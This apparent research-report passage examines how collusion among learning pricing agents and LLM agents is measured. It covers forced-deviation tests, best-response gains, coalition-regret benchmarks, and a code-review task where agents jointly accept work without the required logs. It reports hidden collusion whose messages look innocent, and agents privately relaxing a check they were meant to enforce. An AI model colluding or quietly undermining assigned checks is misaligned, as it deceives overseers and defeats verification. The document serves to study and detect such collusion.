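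Lee concludes that the propensity to collude is a property of the model. The experiment shows large differences between models that share one prompt and one market, but the same model may score differently in another setup. Mean profit gains in markets that mixed these models ranged from −0.11 to 0.92. Experiments by Bichler and colleagues in 2026 show that the surrounding software matters as well. Agents that saw the raw price history and named one price per round kept prices high even when their products were identical. Other agents received a summary of past results and, every 25 rounds, gave a set of probabilities from which the software drew their prices. When these agents played each other, prices moved toward the competitive region.

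Lee and Park (2026), in *Faithful yet Collusive*, tested nine language models in markets with two and three sellers. Even the model whose stated reasoning best matched its pricing charged more than the competitive price in both kinds of market. A score near 1 applies to a particular combination of model, prompt, interface and market, so a tester who reports one should name all four.

### Shared tasks and regret

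A task that agents divide among themselves may have a best possible joint result, even though it has no market price. *Colosseum* uses tasks of this kind, known as distributed constraint optimization problems. Each agent controls some of the choices, and a formula F turns all the choices into a score that the agents are supposed to maximize together.

In one task, the agents act as software engineers who each claim a ticket or skip. The team gains points for every ticket claimed, with more for urgent ones. It loses points when an engineer claims a ticket without the right skills or when two engineers claim the same ticket. The agents discuss their plans and then choose once. Because the score depends only on those choices, a tester can calculate the score for any other set of choices without running the agents again.

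The overall regret is the gap between the best possible score and the score the team achieved, F(x*) − F(x), where x is the set of choices the agents made and x* is the best one. To see who bears the loss, Nakamura and colleagues also credit part of the score to each agent. Agent i's regret is

δᵢ = (the most i could have earned by changing only its own choice) − (what i earned)

The coalition advantage is the average regret of the agents outside the coalition minus the average regret of its members. Suppose the two members of a coalition have regrets of 0 and 2, and the four outsiders have regrets of 1, 3, 4 and 4. The averages are 1 and 3, so the coalition advantage is 2. On the rescaled version that *Colosseum* sometimes reports, 0.5 is a tie and anything higher favors the coalition. The measure compares missed opportunities, so an agent with a poor ticket has no regret if no other choice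 would have earned it more.

Under the paper's formal definition, a coalition is "Δ-collusive" if its choices leave the team's score at least Δ below the best score. Taken literally, this would include two agents that simply chose badly. The experiments therefore use a control group, in which the same agents work on the same tasks with only a public channel. In the main test, two agents also get a private channel, but nobody tells them to collude. In another version, the two are told to maximize their own combined reward.

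*Colosseum* describes an agent's aims as a mixture

(1 − λ) × (the team's score) + λ × (the coalition's score)

where λ is the weight on the coalition's goal. Suppose ticket A is worth 10 to the team and 2 to the coalition, and ticket B is worth 6 to the team and 12 to the coalition. An agent with λ = 0.25 prefers A, by 8 to 7.5, while one with λ = 0.5 prefers B, by 9 to 6. The *specified* λ is the weight that the prompt asks for, and the *empirical* λ is the weight that fits what the agent then does and says. If the prompt asks for none but the behavior fits a positive weight, *Colosseum* speaks of unprompted collusion.

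Nakamura and colleagues infer λ from regret and from a language model's ratings of the messages for collusion, on a scale of 0 to 5. They don't estimate λ as a number, and the agents don't compute it. On a single choice, an agent that picks ticket B because it misread the priorities looks the same as one that favors the coalition.

Agents' actions and messages together distinguish three categories of collusion. Collusion is *direct* when it appears in both, *attempted* when the agents plan it in their messages but don't carry it out, and *hidden* when their actions favor the coalition but their messages look innocent.

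The main results cover 19 models, compared with the control group:

| | Private channel only | Private channel and instruction to favor the coalition |
|---|---|---|
| Models whose coalition advantage rose | 11 of 19 | 15 of 19 |
| Models whose message rating rose by at least 1 point | 2 of 19 | 15 of 19 |

The paper treats the first column as a sign of hidden collusion. But if the private channel had no effect, each model's advantage would be about as likely to rise as to fall, and a fair coin tossed 19 times comes up heads at least 11 times in about one attempt in three. (It comes up heads at least 15 times in about one attempt in a hundred.) In the paper's own significance test, the private channel raised the coalition advantage by an average of 0.31 across all the models, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.52 to 1.19, so there may have been no effect. The message rating rose by 0.51,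 with an interval from 0.35 to 0.71. An appendix accordingly describes unprompted collusion as mainly attempted collusion. Even the rise in the rating could come from having an extra channel rather than from its secrecy, and the paper acknowledges that it cannot fully separate the two.

GPT-4.1 mini had shown a large rise in coalition advantage, so Nakamura and colleagues increased its paired runs from 10 to 50. Its advantage rose by 2.18, with an interval from 0.07 to 4.30. They call this result exploratory because they had picked the model for its large effect. Smaller models tended to show more unprompted collusion in their choices than larger ones, and Claude Opus 4.6 had a consistently low coalition advantage, even with the instruction to favor the coalition. Agents running Kimi K2 tried to collude on the ticket task and failed. Letting them choose first barely helped, because they didn't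 take the better tickets available.

A hospital task shows how an auditor who checks only the team's total score can miss collusion. In the task, departments schedule patients and a separate agent, the provisioner, distributes supplies. When a coalition included the provisioner and was told to benefit itself without reducing the team's score, overall regret stayed at the level of the honest control group, between 0.04 and 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1. The coalition's own regret was low, and it usually had an advantage over the other agents. Coalitions of ordinary departments with the same instructions did much worse for themselves because they controlled too little to benefit.

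### High scores from poor exploration

If the benchmarks are right, a high score establishes that customers are worse off, but it doesn't reveal what keeps the price high.

Abada and Lambin (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence*, studied simple learning programs that operate batteries, buying electricity to store and sell later. The programs' only instruction was to maximize profit, based on past market prices and their own payoffs. They quickly arrived at decisions that looked collusive, although they could not communicate. Abada and Lambin showed that imperfect exploration could produce this result without any sophisticated strategy.

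Chica, Guo and Lerman (2026), in *Learning to Charge More*, show mathematically how Q-learning agents can get stuck in this way. Suppose every cell in both sellers' tables starts at zero, and both sellers happen to charge 1.925 in every round while exploring. With the learning rate of 0.15 used earlier, the first round raises the cell for 1.925 to about 0.05, and later rounds raise it further, while the cells for untried prices stay at zero. When exploration ends, each seller picks the price with the highest entry, so both charge 1.925 from then on. Neither has punished a price cut, because neither has seen one. Chica and colleagues prove that this kind of lock-in has a positive probability and calculate a lower bound for it.

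The same accident can happen at the competitive price, 1.473. If the sellers charge only that price while exploring, they keep charging it and score 0, having learned just as little about the alternatives. Chica and colleagues also identify tables that make the sellers follow a trigger strategy, so a score of 1 can reflect either genuine or spurious collusion.

Abada and Lambin find that when programs explore too little, a regulator may be able to restore socially desirable outcomes by intervening while the programs learn, or by requiring decentralized learning. If retaliation already makes undercutting unprofitable, more exploration may only confirm this.

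## Forcing a deviation and measuring the response

The forced price cut from the earlier examples is a forced-deviation test, which economists also call an impulse-response test. Calvano and colleagues based their 2020 case for collusion largely on it, and researchers have since argued about how much it proves.

### The procedure

With two Q-learning sellers, the test has six steps:

1. Let play settle. Calvano and colleagues waited until neither seller's preferred price had changed in any of the 225 situations for 100,000 rounds in a row.
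2. Switch off learning and random exploration, so that each seller follows a fixed policy.
3. Copy the run and leave one copy undisturbed.
4. In the other copy, override seller 1's price for one round. Seller 2 keeps following its own policy.
5. Return control to seller 1 and record both prices until they settle again.
6. Compare seller 1's profits in the two copies.

The comparison uses the discounted gain from deviating,

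G = d₁ + δd₂ + δ²d₃ + …

where dₜ is seller 1's profit in round t of the disturbed copy minus its profit in the same round of the undisturbed one. If G is negative, the cut didn't pay.

Suppose both sellers have settled at 1.78 and the tester forces seller 1 down to 1.58, which is close to its most profitable price for that round. With δ = 0.95, the calculation might look like this:

| Round | Seller 1's price | Seller 2's price | Seller 1's profit | Difference from 0.323 | Discounted difference |
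|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (forced cut) | 1.58 | 1.78 | 0.355 | +0.032 | +0.032 |
| 2 | 1.54 | 1.54 | 0.250 | −0.073 | −0.069 |
| 3 | 1.62 | 1.62 | 0.279 | −0.044 | −0.039 |
| 4 | 1.70 | 1.70 | 0.304 | −0.019 | −0.016 |
| 5 onward | 1.78 | 1.78 | 0.323 | 0 | 0 |

G is about −0.09, so seller 1 would have done better not to cut. The prices in the first two rounds are close to the averages Calvano and colleagues report for pairs that settled at 1.78, but the recovery is made up for illustration. Some pairs settle into a repeating cycle of prices instead of a constant price. The result then depends on when in the cycle the cut comes, so Calvano and colleagues started the test from every point of the cycle and averaged the results.

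### The drop and return

Calvano and colleagues ran the test on 1,000 trained pairs, whose average profit gain was 0.85. In each pair they forced one seller to cut its price for one round, by the amount that was most profitable in that round. The rival lowered its price in the next round, and both sellers then climbed back to their old prices, usually within five to seven rounds. In more than 95% of cases the cut was unprofitable overall. Every other size of cut gave much the same results. Sellers that had settled at 1.78 responded to large and small cuts alike by dropping their price about 13%, and the cut cost the deviating seller 3% to 4% of its discounted profit.

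Calvano and colleagues had several reasons for calling this punishment. After a small forced cut, both sellers then charged even less than the forced price. Calvano and colleagues argue that this overshooting makes sense as part of a punishment but would be hard to explain if prices were simply drifting back to their earlier level. The seller that made the cut lowered its price further as soon as it regained control, even though its rival's last price was still high. They infer that its policy took the coming price war into account. Across the learning settings they tried, harsher responses were correlated with higher profits (correlation 0.76).

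High prices also mostly disappeared in markets where threats of punishment could not have sustained them. Sellers with no memory of past prices earned little more than expected from the coarse price grid alone. With δ at 0.35, too low for a permanent punishment to deter sellers from undercutting the monopoly price, the profit gain fell to 0.16. Sellers would have had a profit gain of about 0.12 just by charging the nearest permitted price above the competitive one.

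The test can also give the opposite result. When one seller entered and left the market at random, responses to a price cut were mild, and a sizable share of the cuts paid off.

In 2026, Lopes de Moraes and De Losso repeated the experiment with 1,024 pairs, each trained for two million rounds. The average collusion index by price was 0.668. After one agent was forced to cut its price, the rival lowered its own in 1,013 pairs, by an average of 0.303 from a starting price of 1.775. Prices returned to their old path in 1,006 pairs. On average, the agent that made the cut gained 0.035 in the first round and lost 0.208 afterwards. The cut was unprofitable in 946 pairs, or 92%. In the other 78, the rival responded too mildly to cancel the gain.

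The original result therefore holds up well. The dispute is about whether a price drop, a subsequent price recovery and a loss for the deviating seller are enough to establish that the sellers have learned to punish. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso report that Den Boer and colleagues constructed policies that produce all three without being an equilibrium or a reward-punishment scheme.

### Forcing the price up

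Testers can find out what the sellers are responding to by changing the disturbance. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso forced one seller to raise its price to the joint-profit maximum for one round. In 960 of the 1,024 pairs, the rival dropped its price, to about 1.51 on average, and then prices returned as they had after a cut. Epivent and Lambin had already found the same thing in this market.

Retaliating against a price increase has no obvious use as a deterrent. A seller that raises its price from 1.78 to 1.925 while its rival's price stays the same earns about 0.06 less in that round, so it already has no incentive to do this. The increase also gives the rival extra customers.

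Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2023) reply in *Algorithmic collusion* that the behavior still counts as genuine collusion, because the grim trigger strategy, in which punishment is permanent, also punishes price increases. But they find it puzzling that programs would learn this by trial and error. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso accept that a punishment rule may respond to departures in either direction, so the result alone doesn't refute the claim of punishment. It does show that a tester who forces only price cuts can't conclude that the rival is responding specifically to undercutting.

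Epivent and Lambin also tried a price grid that extended further below the competitive price. On that grid, sellers retaliated against price increases toward the competitive level, which is hard to interpret as defending a cartel.

### Returning from anywhere

The return to the old price may have a simpler cause than forgiveness after a punishment. Once learning stops, each pair of last-round prices leads to exactly one pair of next-round prices. There are only 225 possible pairs, so the sequence must eventually revisit one, and from then on it repeats. The repeating part, which may be one pair or several, is called an attractor, and all the pairs that lead to it form its basin.

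Lopes de Moraes and De Losso followed the arrows from every dot. In 914 of the 1,024 pairs, or 89%, there was only one attractor and all 225 dots led to it, so the pair will return to its usual prices after a cut, an increase or a random jump by both sellers. Calvano and colleagues had found the same property in 92% of their pairs and took it as a sign that the sellers had learned to restart cooperation after any disruption, an interpretation that Lopes de Moraes and De Losso dispute.

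A null model helps to show how much of the pattern needs explaining. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso filled 1,024 pairs of tables with random numbers from the same range as the trained ones and ran the forced-deviation test on them. These sellers had learned nothing:

| | Trained pairs | Random pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Tests in which prices returned exactly | 99.2% | 70.4% |
| Average rounds until they returned | 5.1 | 14.1 |
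| Average share of the 225 situations in the largest basin | 99.3% | 77.5% |
| Returns that ended at a price index above 0.3 | 94.2% | 68.2% |

A return to the old price is weak evidence of a strategy, because sellers with meaningless tables return seven times out of ten. Trained sellers return faster and more reliably, usually to a high price.

The null model doesn't fully explain the response to a disturbance. If each entry in a random table is equally likely to be any of the 15 permitted prices, the average response is the middle of the grid, about 1.70. Trained sellers' prices fell to about 1.47, the competitive price. Training somehow left low prices in the situations that follow a disturbance, and a theory of what these sellers learned has to explain why.

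The argument from overshooting is less convincing, however. It would work for a system that moves smoothly back to rest, such as a spring. In a price table, cells for similar situations can contain very different prices, so the price can drop sharply before it recovers even without a rule for punishing deviations.

### Looking for the rule itself

If the sellers had learned to punish, their policies should show it in other ways too. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso first checked that a punishment rule would fit in the sellers' tables by writing two policies by hand, using the same 225 rows as the trained policies. The forgiving policy charges the competitive price whenever the rival's last price was below a threshold, and the cooperative price otherwise. The grim policy uses the same threshold but, once it has charged the competitive price, charges it forever. Against a scripted rival that undercut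 for five rounds, the forgiving policy punished for exactly five rounds and the grim one punished permanently. The trained sellers could therefore have learned a clean punishment rule, but their tables look like scattered noise away from the usual prices.

They also paired each frozen seller with a scripted partner that played grim trigger. Both started at the cooperative price, because the partner would have treated a low starting price as a deviation and priced low from the outset. Of the 2,048 sellers, 1,577 (77%) undercut the partner within four rounds, triggering its permanent punishment, and never returned to cooperation. Against a set of nine scripted partners, the average index was 0.155, and even against a partner that always charged the joint-profit price it was 0.22.

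These results mean that whatever kept prices high with the original partner was not a general rule for recognizing and preserving cooperation. The sellers were frozen, though, so they couldn't learn from the retaliation they suffered. If they were still learning, they might not reject a cooperative partner.

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso also made a comparison that seems less informative. They held each seller's own price at its usual level and recorded how it would respond to each price its rival might have charged. They then compared these responses with the most profitable one-round response to each price. The rank correlation averaged 0.18 and ranged from −0.70 to 0.84 across sellers. A seller with no consistent policy would produce a low correlation, but a seller that punishes might too. For example, a grim trigger policy charges 1.473 after a departure, regardless of which price would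 earn the most that round.

### The best-response gain

The forced-deviation test covers one plan, in which a seller cuts its price for one round and then goes back to its old policy. A seller looking for profit could instead cut again before prices recover, or refuse to join the price war. The best-response gain is how much more a seller could earn with the best possible plan against its partner's actual policy.

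Den Boer and colleagues argued that a systematic test would have to check every possible deviation by one agent. They did this for sellers with only two permitted prices. With 15 prices and 225 situations, there are 15²²⁵ possible policies, a 265-digit number and far too many to try. Dynamic programming finds the best policy without trying them all, by working out the value of each situation from the values of the situations it can lead to.

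Suppose seller 2's policy is frozen. Let s be the current situation (the two prices from the last round) and f(s) the price that seller 2's table gives for it. If seller 1 charges p, it earns π₁(p, f(s)) this round, and the next situation is (p, f(s)). The most it can earn from s onward, V(s), therefore satisfies

V(s) = the largest value, over all 15 prices p, of π₁(p, f(s)) + δ × V(p, f(s))

A simple way to solve this is to start with V = 0 everywhere, work out the right-hand side for every price in every situation, keep the largest result for each situation, and repeat. Each pass takes 225 × 15 = 3,375 calculations and removes at least 5% of the remaining error. After 200 passes the error is below 0.001. The tester also works out U(s), the value of what seller 1 actually does, by using its own table's price instead of the best one. At the settled prices s₀,

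best-response gain = (V(s₀) − U(s₀)) / U(s₀)

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso found an average gain of 17.5%, a median of 16.2% and a maximum of 93.7%. Only 124 of the 2,048 sellers were already playing a best response to their partner, and both sellers were doing so in only one pair. In the same population, the one-round cut lost money in 92% of pairs.

Both results can be true of one pair, as the earlier example of the sellers at 1.78 shows. Seller 2 responds to a cut to 1.58 by charging 1.54. If seller 1 follows its old policy, it also charges 1.54 in round 2, and the cut loses money overall. If seller 1 charges 1.70 in that round instead, the sellers reach (1.70, 1.54), a situation seller 2 has hardly ever been in. Seller 2's table happens to contain a price of 1.85 there, and also for (1.70, 1.85). From round 3 onward, seller 1 can therefore keep charging 1.70 against a rival at 1.85, earning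 0.378 per round instead of 0.323. Even counting the poor second round, the plan raises seller 1's discounted profit by about 14%.

The one-round forced-deviation test starts only from the usual price, so it can't establish that the agents' punishments support an equilibrium. *Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic Collusion in Repeated Games* sets out the condition for this, which comes from the economist Dilip Abreu. At every point on every path, the gain from a one-round departure must be no larger than the loss from the resulting punishment. Checking one-round departures is enough, but they must include departures during a punishment as well as departures from the usual price.

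In 2020, Calvano and colleagues reported that both sellers were playing best responses in about half the pairs, as long as prices stayed on their usual path, and that the average loss from not doing so was 0.2%. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso found one such pair in 1,024. The results may differ because the earlier calculation, as Lopes de Moraes and De Losso read it, checked whether a seller could gain by changing one price and then following its old policy. Calvano and colleagues describe solving a system of linear equations, which fits that reading, because choosing the best price in every later round would make the equations nonlinear. But they also call the resulting policies best responses to the rival, so the reading remains uncertain.

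If that reading is right, the figures are compatible. Calvano and colleagues found an average loss of 1.8% across all 225 situations, including those the sellers normally never reach. A good plan can exploit many such mistakes one after another. They also reported that the sellers very rarely played a policy that was optimal in every situation.

The best-response gain is the stricter test because the one-round cut is one of the plans it considers. If a seller can't gain from the best plan, it can't gain from any. A positive gain refutes the claim that retaliation makes every departure unprofitable, but retaliation may still deter simple price cuts. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso accept this weaker claim and call the deterrence incomplete.

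A low gain from deviating isn't proof of collusion. Two sellers that always charge the competitive price are already playing best responses to each other, so neither would gain by deviating. A tester also has to find high prices and a response to deviations, and should decide beforehand how large a gain still counts as low.

### Why the sellers don't find the better plan

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso attribute the high prices to poor exploration, because the sellers never try the deviations that would be profitable. They suggest the result is a self-confirming equilibrium, in which each player's beliefs are right about what normally happens but may be wrong about everything else.

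In the baseline of Calvano and colleagues, the sellers certainly do try price cuts during training, since random exploration alone updates each cell about 20 times. But they do most of this exploring early on, while the rival is also choosing many of its prices at random, so what they learn about a price cut may not apply to the rival's final policy. No seller has much chance to try a long plan against that final policy, because exploration is almost over by the time the policy settles.

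### Rematching the sellers

If each seller had learned a strategy of its own, it should be able to use that strategy with a new partner. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso tested this by pairing frozen sellers from different training runs that used the same learning method. Averaged over all 225 starting situations, the price index fell 80%, from 0.669 with the original partner to 0.134 across 2,000 new pairings. In 7.4% of the new pairings, prices were below the competitive level.

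Sellers from pairs that had settled at the same price did no better, with an index of 0.138. Sharing a usual price did not give them a common way of returning to it. Different usual prices could still explain some of the result in other pairings, because a seller used to 1.78 and one used to 1.85 might each treat the other's price as a deviation.

This result supports the claim that the behavior is specific to the pair more strongly than the claim that there are no threats. Two textbook grim trigger sellers would also score close to zero on this measure, even with their original partners, because they price high only if they start from the high price. The trained sellers differ because they return to the high price from almost any starting prices with their original partner, but seldom with others.

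Calvano and colleagues had already tried rematching in 2020, with exploration off but learning on. The profit gain fell from 0.85 to about 0.20, then recovered as the new partners adapted. The sellers finished learning in less than a tenth of the original time, although profits ended up somewhat lower than before. When Calvano and colleagues also switched exploration back on, the sellers returned to their original levels of collusion. A regulator who separated two such programs might therefore disrupt their coordination for only tens of thousands of rounds, which could pass quickly in a market where prices change every few seconds.

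A related experiment suggests that retaliation plays a smaller role. According to Lopes de Moraes and De Losso, Eschenbaum and colleagues also rematched frozen sellers, in a version of the market with 20 prices, and saw prices fall to the competitive level on average. But high prices carried over to new partners when each seller could see only its own last price. Such a seller can't respond to a rival's price cut, so retaliation can't have kept those prices high.

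### The case for punishment

The strongest evidence on the other side comes from varying the conditions under which sellers learn. In their 2023 reply, Calvano and colleagues used a market with identical products, a unit cost of 1 and customers who would pay up to 2. They compared random exploration with optimistic initialization, in which every cell starts with an unrealistically high value. The seller tries a price, lowers its value when the profit falls short, and moves on to the next.

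Sellers without memory can't punish a price cut. With random exploration, they almost always ended up at the lowest permitted price above cost, about 1.07, while with optimistic initialization they settled on high prices. The pattern was the same when sellers could remember the last round but cared almost only about the current one. Under random exploration, high prices appeared only as these sellers became more patient, and eventually brought in more than 80% of monopoly profit. The patient sellers also responded to a forced price cut by lowering their own prices, while the sellers with spuriously high prices did not.

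If high prices came only from a failure to discover profitable cuts, they would not obviously depend on memory and patience in this way. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso kept both fixed, so their explanation has not yet been tested against this evidence. Still, δ also affects how sellers learn, because it appears in the formula that updates their tables. In the 2020 experiments, the profit gain rose slightly when δ fell below 0.35, which is the opposite of what a theory of punishment predicts. Calvano and colleagues attributed the rise to δ's effect on learning.

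*Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic Collusion in Repeated Games* assumes that trained sellers follow a simple penal code, the plan of normal and punishment paths described earlier. It calls this a modeling assumption and bases it on the 2020 forced-deviation results, so it shouldn't count as separate evidence. The assumption is also strong, because sellers in a simple penal code can, by definition, never gain by deviating. Calvano and colleagues found that this was very rarely true of the sellers they studied.

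The paper's experiments are more informative. They subtract a penalty from a seller's payoff according to how differently it behaves after a rival's price cut than after other prices. The measure is the total variation distance,

½ × the sum, over all prices p, of |probability of p after a cut − probability of p otherwise|

which is 0 if the seller behaves identically in both cases and 1 if the two sets of responses don't overlap. A second part of the method feeds the sellers invented experiences in which they undercut and nobody retaliates. The two parts together reduced the profit gain from 0.88 to less than 0.01. The penalty alone lowered it partly, and the invented experiences alone hardly changed it.

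The partial effect of the penalty suggests that sellers' responses to each other help keep prices high. It doesn't show whether those responses work as threats, because the penalty discourages any difference in behavior after a price cut, including one that is just part of how a particular pair returns to its usual prices.

### Deep-learning sellers

Evidence from a different kind of learner looks more like textbook collusion. Banerjee (2026), in *Interpreting and Countering Collusion in Deep-Learning Pricing Algorithms*, trained sellers that use a deep Q-network, a neural network that estimates the value of each action. What the network learns in one situation can affect its behavior in similar ones. The demand formula and costs were the same as in the example market. The sellers saw a summary of the last eight rounds, including whether the rival's price had been rising or falling and for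 how long. The average price over 100 runs was 1.646, a price index of about 0.38.

Banerjee then changed the rival's price and held it there for five rounds. The other seller lowered its price by 0.057 after a cut of about 0.157, and raised it by 0.099 after an increase of the same size. These sellers moved their prices in the same direction as the rival's, unlike the Q-learning sellers, which lowered theirs in both cases.

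The design may have encouraged sellers to follow a rival's price changes. Each of a seller's six actions either matches the rival's current price or steps up or down from it. A seller that always matched would also lower its price after a cut and raise it after an increase, without any policy of punishment. Ruling out this explanation would require showing that the responses make undercutting unprofitable.

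Banerjee's other forced-deviation test separates the immediate profit from the later loss for one kind of price cut. In the ordinary market, retaliation made a three-step cut unprofitable. Banerjee then changed the market so that a seller making a deep enough cut received some committed customers for a limited time, whatever its rival did next. The same cut became profitable, and sellers trained in this market charged an average of 6.2% above the competitive level, compared with 11.8% in the ordinary market. This supports the view that the expected loss from retaliation matters to these sellers, although the guaranteed customers would make a cut more attractive even without the threat of retaliation. Banerjee did not calculate a best-response gain in these tests, so a seller may still have been able to profit from a longer plan.

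### How far the audit reaches

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso studied one market, with one demand formula, one baseline price grid, δ = 0.95 and sellers that use tables. Their training also differed from the original. They stopped after a fixed two million rounds and restarted play from random prices every 10,000 rounds, while Calvano and colleagues let play continue until the policies were stable.

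To find out whether this mattered, they trained five more pairs by the original rule. In all five, the drop and return appeared and the one-round cut was unprofitable. Four of the five sellers they tested against the grim trigger partner undercut it. The average best-response gain was 10.4%, clearly smaller than 17.5% but still well above zero. Five pairs are too few to tell whether longer training would reduce the gain further.

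The price grid is another reason for caution. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso increased the number of permitted prices from 15 to 100 without increasing the training, the price index fell from 0.64 to 0.24. If both sellers charged the same price, an index of 0.24 would correspond to a profit gain of a little under 0.4. Calvano and colleagues reported a profit gain of 0.70 with 100 prices. What the sellers learn evidently depends on how they train as well as on the market.

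With any agents that can run in a simulation, a tester can force prices up or down, bring in scripted partners, or swap partners. But counting the 225 situations and computing the exact best response require a policy that someone can read in full. For a neural network or a language model, the tester can still search for a profitable plan, for example by training a new agent against a frozen copy of one seller. Any plan that earns more than the original seller did sets a lower bound on the best-response gain and refutes the claim that departures are unprofitable. If the search finds nothing, a better plan may still exist.

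## Telling coordination from agents that behave alike

Forcing one agent to deviate shows whether another agent reacts. Claims about language-model agents often rest on the weaker evidence that two agents did the same thing. A common cause, such as a shared model, prompt, task or human operator, can make agents act alike without any contact. Similarly, students may hand in the same wrong answer because they copied from each other or because they learned from the same faulty textbook.

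### Joint approval without contact

Suppose two agents review the same pieces of bad work, and each approves 80% of them. If their decisions were independent, both would approve the same piece 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of the time. A tester finds that they do so 68% of the time and suspects collusion.

But the pieces may differ. Suppose half are easy, so both agents always approve them, and half are hard, so each agent approves them only 60% of the time. Each agent still approves 80% overall, but the joint rate is now

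½ × (1 × 1) + ½ × (0.6 × 0.6) = 0.68

with no interaction at all. More generally, if both agents have the same approval rate on any given piece,

joint rate = (average approval rate)² + variance of the approval rate across pieces

which here is 0.64 + 0.04. The variance can be larger. If the agents always approve 80% of the pieces and never approve the rest, the joint rate is 80%, the highest possible for two agents that each approve 80%. Two copies of a model that always gives the same answer to the same text would behave like this. So no joint rate is evidence of coordination until the tester knows how approval varies from piece to piece.

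Suppose the tester knows which pieces are easy and which are hard, and expects two agents with no contact to jointly approve 68% of them. The agents jointly approve 75 pieces out of 100. Agents with no contact would reach 75 or more about 8% of the time, so this is weak evidence of collusion. The evidence is somewhat stronger if the tester looks at the hard pieces separately. Both agents would approve all 50 easy pieces anyway, so the other 25 joint approvals come from the 50 hard pieces, where independent agents would be expected to produce 18. They would produce 25 or more about 3% of the time. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true joint approval rate of 75%, the tester needs about 330 pieces if easy and hard ones are analyzed together, and about 190 if they are separated.

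These figures treat every piece as a separate observation, but episodes from one long run are not independent, because the agents remember what happened earlier. Cahyono therefore computes uncertainty by resampling whole histories instead of single episodes. For example, if 100 episodes come from ten runs, and outcomes within a run have a correlation of 0.5, they carry about as much information as 18 independent episodes. The 95% margin of error around 68% is then about 21 points, so a result of 75% means very little.

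### Controls that remove the contact

A *solo condition* measures how often one agent approves each piece when there is no other agent. The tester runs it several times per piece and counts how often two separate runs both approve. If the agents in real pairs both approve clearly more often than this, being in a pair matters, though possibly only because the prompt mentions a partner.

A *no-contact condition* avoids that problem. Both agents get the full two-agent prompt and the usual rewards, but the software blocks their messages or replaces them with recorded ones from another run. If the joint rate falls when contact stops, that points to coordination. If the rate stays the same, the common cause is enough to explain it.

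In a *scripted partner* test, the tester replaces one agent with a program that always approves or always rejects. If the agents were coordinating, the remaining agent should approve more often when paired with the program that always approves. If it approves just as often with the program that always rejects, it is not approving in return for its partner's approval.

A tester who already has several runs on the same tasks can use *reshuffled pairings* without any new runs. The tester pairs the first agent's verdict in one run with the second agent's verdict on the same piece in a different run. The two agents still share the model, the prompt and the task, but they had no contact with each other. If real pairs jointly approve 75% of pieces and reshuffled pairs 68%, something that happened within the runs accounts for the seven-point difference. It could be contact between the agents or an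 outside event that affected both in the same run. Information-theoretic measures of dependence between agents need the same kind of baseline.

*Conditioning on task difficulty* means comparing pieces of equal difficulty, as in the example with the hard pieces. An excess that persists in this comparison points to coordination. The tester should measure difficulty in solo runs, because grouping pieces by something the agents' interaction affects, such as the length of their discussion, can hide coordination.

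### A rule the agents could not follow

The code-checking task described earlier is a version of an environment that Shi, Zhang and Yang (2026) built for *Emergent Collusion in Long-Horizon LLM Agent Interaction*. In the original, two agents running the same model work together for ten episodes. In each episode, each agent first solves its own task, such as analyzing code, searching data or extracting records. The agents then exchange 200-character messages for five rounds, rather than the two in the earlier version, and give their verdicts under the same rule about complete logs. The logs averaged 5,289 characters, according to *Im dłużej i częściej agenty AI ze sobą kooperują*, a report on the study in the Polish newspaper Rzeczpospolita. Five messages can carry only 1,000 characters, so the agents must still reject every time under the rule.

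Each verdict that matches the true quality of the work earns 10 points. *PROVE* (Luo, Fu and colleagues, 2026) ran the same environment with Qwen3.6-27B, which solved about 87% of its tasks. Accepting a partner's work without the log therefore earns 8.7 points on average, and rejecting it earns 1.3. These averages don't depend on what the partner decides, so an agent, unlike a seller that charges a high price, can gain by breaking the rule alone.

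Shi and colleagues tested ten models from the GPT, Claude, Gemini, Gemma, Qwen and DeepSeek families. In 93.6% of runs, both agents accepted without the log in at least one episode. Rzeczpospolita reports that this happened in 66% of all episodes and became the norm in 79% of runs. Luo and colleagues calculate that, on ten of the task sequences, the rate ranged from 14% of episodes for Gemma 4 31B to 85% for Gemini 3.7 Flash. Claude Opus 4.6 solved the most tasks on those sequences, and its agents jointly broke the rule in 82% of episodes.

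The reward isn't a complete explanation. When Shi and colleagues rewarded agents just for accepting, the rate for Gemini 3.7 Flash fell from 72% to zero. The newspaper's interpretation is that the agents broke the rule only when they could justify doing so as a way of judging the work correctly.

### Three routes to joint acceptance

Shi and colleagues used the transcripts to identify three ways joint acceptance began. The percentages below are the newspaper's, and each is for a model that typically took that route.

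| Route | Typical model | Does it need interaction? |
|---|---|---|
| The agents openly agree to accept | Gemini 3.7 Flash, 90% | Yes, for the agreement, but perhaps not for the acceptance |
| One agent accepts and the other follows | GPT-5.6 Luna, 62.5% | Yes, if the second agent would otherwise have kept rejecting |
| Both agents relax the rule separately | Claude Opus 4.6, 68% | Not with the partner's verdicts or proposals |

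Even an open agreement, which looks like the clearest case of coordination, may not be what caused the agents to act together. The Gemini 3.7 Flash agents note that the log will not fit and promise each other to accept, but they might have accepted an episode later without the promise. Joint acceptance doesn't require a promise in this environment, because all 15 of the GPT-6-Luna pairs whose histories Cahyono saved reached it without an explicit agreement. To find out whether the promise made a difference for Gemini 3.7 Flash, a tester would have to block it and see whether the agents accepted later or not at all.

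The second route is harder to establish, because one agent will usually accept before the other even if they never influence each other. Suppose each agent independently gives in at episode 2, 3, 4 or 5, with equal probability. They will give in at different times in three runs out of four, and each of those runs will look like a leader and a follower. An agent could notice what its partner did, because the feedback after each episode includes whether the partner judged its work correctly, but the order of events doesn't show that the agent used this information. Cahyono's summary of the same study lists only explicit agreement and private relaxation as ways collusion began, so following and relaxing separately may not be clearly distinct.

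In the third route, the agents behave alike because they have the same model, the same impossible rule and the same repeated feedback. An agent that rejects correct work learns that its verdict was wrong. After each episode it writes a private note to itself, and eventually it concludes in a note that the rule needs a looser reading. Luo and colleagues report that, in the transcripts Shi and colleagues released, all 100 Claude Opus 4.6 agents wrote such a note before they first accepted without the log. The partner matters only because the feedback depends on its work being correct, and the partner doesn't have to accept or propose anything.

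This third route still counts as collusion under this report's broad definition, because the agents gain points while undermining the check they were supposed to perform. But cutting the channel between them would probably not stop it.

### Applying the controls to one model

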